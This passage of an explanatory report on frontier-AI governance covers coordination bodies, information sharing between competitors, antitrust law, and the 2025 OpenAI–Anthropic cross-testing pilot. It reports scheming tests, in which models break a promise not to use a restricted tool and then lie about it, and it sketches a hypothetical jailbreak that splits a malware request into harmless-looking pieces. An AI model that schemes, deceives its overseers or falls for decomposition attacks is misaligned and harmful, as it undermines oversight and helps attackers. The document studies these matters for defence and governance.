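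Other campaigning organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, stayed. This suggests that some groups value membership even without the influence Access Now wanted, though it may also mean that they gain nothing by leaving.

### A consortium open to almost anyone

The US government set a much lower bar for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started in February 2024 with just over 200 members and later grew to more than 280. Applicants had to describe the expertise, data or tools they could contribute. They did not have to show that they could build a frontier model, so a university department could join on the same terms as Google. The Frontier Model Forum was also a founding member, so the six companies were represented both through the Forum and through their own memberships.

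Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under such an agreement, the government can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the partner, so each member covers the cost of its own work. This is easier for a company with a policy department than for a university group that has to fit the work around teaching and grant applications, so some members may not be able to do much.

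The government also controlled the terms. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement had removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills expected of members and added a request to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The name change in May 2026 continued this shift. Members who disliked the new terms could leave rather than sign, but they could not vote the terms down.

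Openness therefore does little to protect members when one party can rewrite the agreement, but it does make changes visible. Because hundreds of organisations received the new terms, reporters soon learned what they were.

### A framework that only some developers could read

In the summer of 2026 the same government chose a closed process for a more sensitive task. An executive order of 2 June required officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it.

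On 4 August officials went through the text of the AI framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to companies in the process. The June order did not require it to publish anything. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so even the invited companies have had to rely on memory.

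Reports differ on how much influence those companies had. On the day of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had shared a draft and that industry had sent back edits. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text. If Axios is right, some of the companies helped write the terms under which they would be reviewed.

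Outsiders know the framework's contents only from anonymous sources. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before its release, Nolan reported. The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said that it doesn't clearly define either term. Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that open-weight models are exempt (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

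Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations. It is unclear whether the exemption hurts them. A company catching up with the leaders avoids a month of government review, which could be an advantage. But customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved, and a developer that wanted the approval would not know whether it could submit a model. Nolan found this uncertainty even among companies working with open weights.

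On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they ask the government to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that it may need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. They argue that a framework only the largest companies have seen may influence market structure and enable regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

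The coalition is unusually broad, which makes it hard to dismiss the demand as partisan. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which lean conservative, signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. However, the signatories are mostly advocacy groups and think tanks, none is a well-known AI developer, and the smaller laboratories in Nolan's report are anonymous. The claim that secrecy damages small developers is plausible, but so far others have mostly made it on their behalf.

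Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued on 1 September to enforce a freedom of information request. It wants to know what the framework contains, which companies are taking part and what legal authority it rests on. Allen (2026) argued on the group's behalf, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The framework is voluntary in name. Whether Allen's claim is accurate or exaggerated depends on whether companies can decline a review without trouble, which nobody outside the process can check.

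The administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of withheld material covers 30 records and 60 pages, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported. The government withheld the seven-page framework itself partly under an exemption that mainly protects its internal deliberations. That argument is weaker because officials had gone through the text with outside companies.

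### Why a small group can be worth having

There are good reasons to keep some meetings small. A security chief who has to describe an unrepaired weakness will say more to five counterparts with similar weaknesses than to an audience of 280. Small groups can also agree on a text without months of consultation, and they keep secrets better.

The risk of a leak rises quickly as a group adds members. If each of n members sees a confidential file and independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

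| Members who see the file | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 150 | 78% |
| 280 | 94% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and real members are not equally careful, but the calculated risk depends on how many members see the file. A consortium of 280 that shows it to six members has the same 6 per cent risk as a club of six. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason to restrict access to particular material than to refuse membership.

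The evidence for the other advantages is mixed. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch, so having very few members did not make them quick. The White House meeting was not very secret either, since the press reported its exemption for open models the next morning. Outsiders got a partial and possibly inaccurate account, which may be worse for everyone than publication, because developers cannot comply with or properly challenge terms they know only by rumour.

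### How a closed group can favour its own members

A closed group can write rules that suit its members without intending any harm, because members naturally treat what they can already do as a reasonable standard. The White House framework contains a possible example. During a review, companies must reportedly limit their own employees' use of the model and keep it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. A frontier company may already have most of this. A smaller developer might have to build it from scratch, and if the requirement later became a general standard, the cost could keep that developer out of the market.

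A small developer involved in the decision could have pointed out the problem and perhaps suggested a cheaper option, such as a secure facility shared by several firms, which others have little reason to think of.

The public is also missing from these meetings. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argued that any governing structure must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and cited a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The same concern about representation and accountability applies to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a coordination body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding. Polls are not a way to work out how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, and a board that represents every interest might be too slow to complete such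 tests. Austin's argument is stronger on value judgements, such as how much delay a given risk justifies, because company staff have no special expertise in these.

### Arrangements between a club and an open consortium

A body can combine open membership with restricted access. Most of the available methods are already common in trade associations and open-source software, and they work better together than alone.

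**Tiers** give different members different rights, and they can attract a large and varied membership. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which looks after shared open-source tools for AI agents, passed 300 members in less than a year, and recent arrivals at its Gold level include the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. In many such foundations, however, a higher fee also buys more influence over the board, so a small group of wealthy members can still dominate. For safety work, it would be fairer to base access to sensitive material on whether a member needs it and can protect it, so that a small security firm might see a file that a large bank does not.

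**Scaled fees** let small organisations join, but they do little to reduce a body's dependence on its largest members. Suppose a body needs $3 million a year, and six large companies pay $450,000 each while 60 small developers pay $5,000 each. The small developers would be 91 per cent of the members and provide 10 per cent of the money. If one large company left, the body would lose 15 per cent of its income, more than if all the small developers left. The large companies would have that leverage under any voting rules, so a commitment to pay for several years, like the Forum's, is still useful.

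**Elected seats** work only if the voting rules suit the membership. The 60 small developers would choose the entire board if each member had one vote, and the six large companies would choose it if votes were proportional to fees. It is better for each group to elect its own directors. A board of nine could have three directors from large companies, three from small developers, and three from academic and civil society groups. No group could then pass anything alone, but any two could outvote the third, so the large companies would worry about a vote to disclose their secrets. The body could require a majority within each group for decisions about confidential material and a simple majority for the rest. If it required a majority within each group for every decision, any two directors from the same group could block all its work.

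**Observers** attend meetings without a vote. Observer status suits a body whose members are not ready to share control, and it lets a university group find out whether full membership would be worth the time. But the body may use observers only to gain credibility. Observers who must leave for every important item, and may not talk about the others, get almost nothing in return. They should at least be able to put items on the agenda and publish an objection.

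**Published minutes** can inform people who will never attend the meetings without exposing anything dangerous. The Forum's proposal for reporting biological safety tests separates what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. Minutes could follow the same division, with each decision, the alternatives and the votes made public and technical details kept in a restricted annex.

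Officials could have followed this pattern in the White House framework by publishing the definition of a covered model, the length of the review, how to apply and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, while keeping the test questions secret. This would have protected the government's legitimate secrets and let a small developer work out whether the rules applied to it. Any body that adopts this approach should set the publication date for its minutes in its founding rules, because members who have just made an unpopular decision will usually delay publication if they can.

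## Sharing safety information between competitors

Once a coordination body has settled its membership, the members have to decide what to tell one another. An attacker who finds a jailbreak for one company's model will probably try it on another's, and the second company can prepare if the first one warns it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues observe in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that hostile states share tools and methods across their campaigns, while defenders often work in isolation.

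A company takes a risk when it warns a competitor, because the warning shows where its own defences failed. Information sharing is usually voluntary, unlike incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a defined harmful event. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends keeping the two separate, because companies will share less with their peers if doing so could trigger a duty to report.

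### What the Forum's members agreed to share

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Forum had also briefed members on lessons from work that one of them had published, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. This was an easier way to practice sharing because published work contains no secrets.

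The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has tampered with.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who the attackers are, how they get in, or the technical traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern*, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

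The last category is probably the hardest for a company to report on. A company that warns competitors that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also tells them how good the model is.

Recipients may apply what they learn only to a covered use, which is a purpose that the agreement permits. The Forum lists nine:

| Covered use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
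| Safe development of models | Change its training to close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluation possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
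| Monitoring and detection | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair gaps in its own systems |

A recipient is not allowed to use a warning to plan a product or win over the sender's customers, but a breach would be hard to prove. An engineer who reads how a rival's safeguard failed cannot forget it when designing the next commercial model, and training that closes a safety gap may make a model more useful in other ways. Compliance with the list of covered uses therefore depends heavily on the recipient's honesty, although the list gives the sender grounds for complaint if a breach is discovered. Felstead noted in late 2025 that very few details of how the exchange works were public.

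The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that focusing on a short list of serious risks brings together the teams who build the defences and gives them information they can act on. The complaints about irrelevant data in Automated Indicator Sharing suggest the Forum is right. A narrow scope also keeps prices and launch plans out of the conversation, which matters for antitrust reasons.

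However, the agreement leaves out most of the everyday harm that chatbots do, such as helping with fraud or giving bad advice to someone in distress. Smaller developers and charities see a lot of this harm, but the Forum's channel does not cover it.

### One warning from discovery to feedback

The Forum's members do not publish their warnings, so the following example is invented. Company A notices that a group of accounts is getting its model to write malicious software by splitting the job into forty harmless-looking requests. Its security team tries the same method 50 times and succeeds 34 times (68 per cent). This confirms the vulnerability, and the team starts work on a fix.

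Before company A shares a finding, a lawyer checks whether it belongs to one of the agreed categories, whether the draft mentions anything competitors should not discuss, and whether privacy law or a customer's contract protects any of the data. If everyone has accepted the categories in advance, reviewing a routine jailbreak might take a day. A lawyer who started from first principles each time might need two weeks, and the attackers could have moved on by then.

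The security team then deletes customers' names and the name of an unreleased model, which doesn't make the report any less useful. It is harder to decide whether to explain why A's filter failed to catch the requests. The explanation would help the other companies more than anything else in the report, but it would also reveal how the filter works. The team leaves it out and keeps the attack pattern, twelve sample requests and the success rate.

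The Forum sends the report to named security staff at the other five companies. Company B tries the attack 50 times and succeeds 5 times. Company C succeeds 41 times out of 50, so it is even more exposed than A. By Friday, C has changed its safeguards and reduced the successes to 2 in 50. Company D's contact is on holiday, and nobody there opens the report.

While testing its own repair, C finds a variation of the attack that gets past A's new fix, and sends it back. A has now gained something from the 60 hours its staff spent on the report, so it has a reason to write the next one. C may be embarrassed by its 82 per cent, and the Forum could pass on the variation without naming C. But with only five recipients, A could probably guess the source, particularly as it could test its rivals' public models in an afternoon.

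D's silence is also a problem, because if only one of five companies replies, A cannot tell whether the other four were safe or never checked. A one-line reply from each recipient would tell A which, and would give the Forum most of the figures it needs to show that the exchange works.

### What the Forum has reported so far

The Frontier Model Forum described its first results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had supported work on their own models. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it added that the shared information had led to concrete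 improvements across member companies.

These are the right kind of results, but the Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, how many led to a change, or how many of the six companies contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether security teams use the channel every day or have sent only a dozen messages through it.

The Forum may have good reason to withhold a detailed breakdown, since in a group of six it could reveal which company had suffered an attack. Yearly totals would carry much less risk. The Forum could report, for example, that members had sent 180 warnings, that 40 of these had led to changes and that at least four companies had contributed, without exposing any company.

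The Forum plans to include nonmember companies in the exchange, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also intends to set up channels with governments and to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. It has not named any companies or set any dates. Smaller developers could benefit from the tools, but the Forum has not promised them a place in the exchange. A nonmember that joins will also have to accept rules that six competitors wrote, and it could reasonably ask who decides disputes about covered use.

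### What antitrust law lets competitors discuss

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

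Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports, is unlikely to raise serious concerns. If someone did challenge it, a court would probably uphold it under the rule of reason. The analysis suggests a rough order of risk:

| What the companies exchange or agree | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, safety findings and test methods | Low | The exchange has a clear public benefit and need not affect prices or output |
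| Access to an unreleased model | Moderate | A rival may be able to work out commercial plans from it |
| Launch dates, future prices or customer data | High | Companies can use these to coordinate without ever making a formal agreement |
| A joint pause in development | High | It restricts output |
| A minimum price to pay for safety work | Very high | It is price fixing, and good intentions are no defence |

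Under antitrust law, how companies respond to a warning can matter more than its content. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work and notify the others, who would also pause. If each company decides for itself after hearing the news, there is little legal risk, because a violation requires an agreement. If the companies have contracted to stop whenever one of them fails, they have probably agreed to restrict output. Using a shared outside auditor with objective tests would give them a better argument that the rule of reason should apply. A pause required by statute would not break antitrust law.

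The same warning, for example that a model can help make a biological weapon, can be fairly safe or quite dangerous to send, depending on what the companies have promised to do next. A body that shares warnings should make sure that each recipient decides independently how to respond, and should record this.

Informal reassurance from a regulator does not remove the antitrust risk. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a successful plaintiff can normally recover three times the damage an agreement caused.

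### The withdrawn guidelines and what might replace them

From 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines on how they would assess cooperation between competitors. They would apply the rule of reason to an agreement that was reasonably necessary to achieve a real benefit. The guidelines also set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that cooperation was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research where at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

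The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The Sherman Act did not change, and the guidelines had never bound the agencies, but company lawyers lost the document they would have used to predict how an enforcer would react.

This loss is easy to exaggerate. Felstead concedes that the safety zones would probably not have helped frontier companies, because they are too large and too few. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement only three months after the withdrawal, so uncertainty evidently did not stop them from exchanging warnings, though it may have made the agreement narrower. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the two agencies were working on new guidelines.

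Felstead surveys several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- *Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993.* This law already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research under a contract, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to the actual damage, which would be $50 million in the example above. It excludes restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, short and open to review.
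- *Pass a new exemption for sharing information about frontier risks.* The Law Reform Institute has drafted one, with a proposed power for the agencies to ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
- *Issue new guidelines or a joint policy statement* that promises a safe harbour for AI safety work. The agencies issued a similar statement on cybersecurity in 2014.
- *Ask for a business review letter*, in which the Department of Justice tells companies how it may respond to a specific plan.

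Legislation would last longest, but Congress is slow. The agencies could issue guidance much sooner, although a later administration could reverse it and it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A business review letter has the same weaknesses, but companies can request one today. A coordination body with a definite plan would lose little by requesting one, and a company's complaints about legal uncertainty are less convincing if it has never asked for a letter.

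Cooperation between competitors became politically harder in the autumn of 2026. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported in September that OpenAI had been working with its two main competitors for several weeks. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse.

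Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust protection companies need. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues in effect that companies already have more freedom to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection.

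Miller's view is more persuasive when applied to exchanging warnings, which the Forum's members have done for over a year and a half without an exemption. The critics are mostly suspicious of a joint slowdown, which would restrict what customers can buy and could stop other companies from catching up with the leaders. Companies that ask for legal protection for both at once may fail to get the more modest protection for warnings because of doubts about a slowdown.

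### A cybersecurity law close to expiry

Felstead models a proposed exemption on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This law allows private organisations to exchange, for cybersecurity purposes, signs of a cyberattack or defensive measures against one without violating antitrust law. It also protects companies from some legal liability when they share such information with the government.

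The Act covers part of what AI companies want to share. The Forum's "threats" category fits the Act reasonably well, since a warning that someone is trying to break into a company's servers concerns an attack on an information system. Some jailbreaks may qualify too. But a discovery that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is not obviously about cybersecurity, so companies that share information about capabilities of concern probably have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

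Even this partial protection may not last. The Act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown and was due to expire again at the end of September 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). A temporary extension keeps its protections in place until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

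The latest extension added about ten weeks, which is of little use to a company deciding whether to build a sharing system over several years. A coordination body would be wise to design its exchange to be lawful without the Act, and to treat the exemption as an extra safeguard while it lasts.

### Using a safety channel against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It is adversarial when it breaks the terms on which the stronger model's owner sells access.

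Competitors can detect copying much better together. Suppose a copier sends 30,000 suspicious requests to each of three companies, and each company investigates a customer only after 50,000. None of them investigates, although together they have received 90,000. If they compare the payment details or internet addresses behind the accounts, they can find the copier without exchanging secrets about their models.

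The companies worry that Chinese imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). One reasonable argument for this is that a copier who trains a model on thousands of a chatbot's answers about hacking may reproduce the original's skill without its refusals. If the copier then releases the new model's weights, nobody can recall them.

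But distillation also threatens the companies' income, because it lets competitors offer similar abilities at a lower price without paying for the original research. Semafor noted that Chinese start-ups were trying to reach more customers overseas, and Chinese state media described the report as evidence of American "anxiety" about China's progress. State media have their own reasons to say so, but the difficulty remains even if one rejects their account, because a channel that companies built to protect the public now also protects those companies from cheaper rivals.

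Sharing lists of suspicious accounts also affects people who have no connection with China. A small developer or university group may send a large number of requests for a legitimate reason, such as building a safety test. If three companies share a list and all close the group's account, the group loses access to many frontier models in one day, possibly without learning why. Agreements between competitors to refuse the same customer can also raise antitrust concerns. It would be safer for the companies to share the evidence, decide separately whether to close the account, and give the customer a way to appeal.

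The companies can have both safety and commercial motives without using one to hide the other. One way to tell the motives apart is to look at what the companies share. If they cared only about safety, they would give priority to copiers seeking dangerous abilities and would want to know what safeguards the copied model had. They would care much less about someone copying a chatbot's pleasant manner for a customer service product. It is not publicly known whether the exchange makes this distinction. The Forum could publish its criterion and count distillation warnings separately, so that outsiders could see whether commercial work was crowding out the original purpose.

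### How widely to share a finding

Every finding raises the question of who else should have it. The Forum's proposal for biological safety tests, with its division between the public, trusted experts and the company itself, is a useful starting point. A company that had just tested a new model might apply it like this:

| Who sees it | What the company might share | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
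| The public | That it ran the tests, what kind they were and what it concluded | Outsiders can hold the company to its conclusion |
| Trusted experts | Detailed scores, methods and the areas where the model was most helpful | Specialists can check whether the conclusion follows |
| The company only | Questions and answers that would work as instructions | The company can repair the model without spreading the danger |

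The middle group is the hardest to define. If it is too small, the experts in it may all be friends of the company, but each added member makes a leak more likely.

A simple calculation can help decide how many developers should receive an early warning. Suppose a leaked jailbreak would do $5 million of damage while most models are still vulnerable, and each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak by about one percentage point. Each recipient then adds an expected cost of $50,000. If an early warning would save a small developer $20,000, it is better to wait before warning that developer. Once the largest companies have repaired their models, a leak might do only $1 million of damage. The expected cost of warning the small developer then falls to $10,000, which is less than the warning would save, so the developer should now receive it.

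The figures are made up, but the calculation has some practical consequences. Warnings should go out in stages as repairs are made, on dates that a body can set in advance. The order should depend on how much each developer stands to lose, which doesn't always depend on its size. A small company whose model runs in hospitals might save $80,000 from the same warning, and should get it on the first day. If criminals are already trading the jailbreak openly, a leak adds almost no danger, and secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

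Biological information is different because a software update can't make a working recipe for a pathogen harmless. The expected harm from a leak stays high for years, so the company may have to keep some results private permanently. It should still tell the public that those results exist.

### A warning about cryptography

In December 2026, two frontier companies had to make this decision about a finding that could affect almost everyone who uses the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

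OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that the weaknesses they had found in cryptographic standards posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They recommended a faster move to those standards and promised to complete their own move by mid-2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards.

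Withholding the names did less harm than it might have, because the remedy is the same in every case. A bank can start replacing its old cryptography without knowing which part is weak. However, it does not know which systems to replace first and cannot judge how urgent the work is.

The way the news came out made this worse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of seemingly mixed messages that even cybersecurity experts struggled to interpret. On Monday Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. On Wednesday the National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for the move to post-quantum methods to speed up immediately, while another official statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". The companies did not explain themselves until Saturday. By then, according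 to CyberScoop, people online were speculating that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin had also fallen sharply.

A joint statement on Wednesday with the same contents as Saturday's would have revealed nothing more to an attacker, and might have prevented much of the alarm. When organisations share a dangerous finding privately, they should therefore also agree on what they will say if the news gets out.

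The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, in support of continuing such research. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), had appeared the day before their statement. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself, and argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories.

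Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it. Her argument supports the two companies less fully than their citation suggests. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent peer review, while the companies said they had consulted the government but did not mention any outside cryptographers. Until some outside cryptographers can examine the work, everyone else has to take on trust the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Outsiders also cannot check that the companies told the government "promptly" without knowing the discovery dates.

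### How security experts rank sharing

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among possible priorities, behind only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing. The study drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. After initial interviews, 14 participants scored the priorities in a workshop, and seven more experts judged how difficult each would be.

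The exact rankings mean little with so few participants. In a group of 14, one person changing a score by three points would move the average by about 0.2, which could be enough to reorder items with close scores. Sharing was one of only two priorities to make the top ten on both lists, which is more informative than its exact rank.

Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and helped to design the study, and another co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclosed this in detail, and the research organisation RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. Irregular could profit directly from new specifications for simulated attacks, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The conflict is less worrying for information sharing, which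 the disclosure does not list among the recommendations that match Irregular's services.

Gekker and colleagues recommend dedicated, trusted systems that connect AI companies with the rest of industry and with government. They want information to flow both ways, so the government would also share classified threat intelligence with the companies. That would make the exchange fairer and give companies more reason to keep sending warnings. They also recommend a standard vocabulary for AI security, which would reduce the chance that two companies use the same word for different problems.

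They also recommend government-supported background checks for company staff who work with sensitive AI systems. A coordination body could use similar checks to decide who receives its most dangerous material, which would be fairer than relying on personal connections. But the checks could exclude foreign researchers, who make up much of many university groups, and a small developer might have nobody who qualifies. The body would then need another way to warn people who are excluded, such as a short notice that describes the fix but not the attack.

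## Testing a competitor's models

A company chooses what to reveal when it warns a competitor, but it has much less control when the competitor tests its model, because nobody knows beforehand what the tests will find. That unpredictability also makes the tests useful, since a company's own staff tend to look for failures they already expect. Anthropic argued, in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, that no single research team can explore every productive idea for a test.

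OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. They later negotiated a second, legally binding round, but dropped it.

### What the two companies have to agree

The tester needs access to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of requests and collect the answers. Access to a released model is enough to find many faults. But for the results to influence whether the owner launches a model, the tester needs access before the launch, when a leak would do the most commercial damage.

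The owner may also have to switch off some safeguards. Companies use separate filters to block dangerous requests to a model, and a tester who leaves them on may learn only that the filters work. Turning them off lets the tester see what the model would do if they failed. The results will then look worse than what an ordinary customer would see, so the published report has to explain the difference.

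In return, the owner needs limits on what the tester may do with the model's answers. A competitor could use them to train its own model or quote them in an advertisement. The agreement should restrict use of the answers to safety work, name the staff who may see them and set a date for deleting them.

The model's owner should also have time, perhaps 30 days, to read the transcripts and point out errors, but it should not be able to veto publication. The tester could publish any objections it rejects. The two companies should agree on these terms before anyone has seen a result, since a company whose model has just done badly has a reason to delay.

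### The pilot of summer 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), they published their findings simultaneously in late August, so neither could wait to see how critical the other was before publishing.

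OpenAI (2025) grouped its tests into four kinds:

| Test | What OpenAI measured | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's rules when a user tries to override them | Perfect scores on one test of guarding a password, level with o3, and slightly ahead of o3 when instructions conflicted |
| Jailbreaks | Whether a model's built-in safeguards withstand 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | Generally robust, but scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
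| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it cannot look anything up | Few invented facts, but refusal rates of up to 70 per cent |
| Scheming | Whether a model misbehaves in 13 staged tasks and then lies about it | Sonnet 4 among the best, with o3; Opus 4 weaker when its reasoning was enabled |

The jailbreak scores were misleading at first because the automated grader made mistakes. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the supposed failures and concluded that these mistakes accounted for most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's best. The grader had sometimes marked a tactful refusal as a failure, which affected every model but happened more often with Claude. A less conscientious tester could have published the raw scores, and Anthropic would have needed the transcripts to show what was wrong with them.

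The hallucination results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer short factual questions, so they gave more right answers than the Claude models and many more wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 and another answers 30, and half of each model's answers are right. The first gives 45 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and the second gives 15 of each. The first is better if a right answer does more good than a wrong answer does harm, and the second is better if a wrong answer does more harm. A company that writes pub quizzes should therefore choose the first model, and one that gives medical advice should choose the second.

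For the scheming tests, OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model. In one task, an AI agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that using it would give a much better outcome. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. Even a perfect score on a task leaves some doubt, because a model that schemes 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without scheming (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

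Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes AI agents built on Claude that generated thousands of interactions. An investigator agent also examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns.

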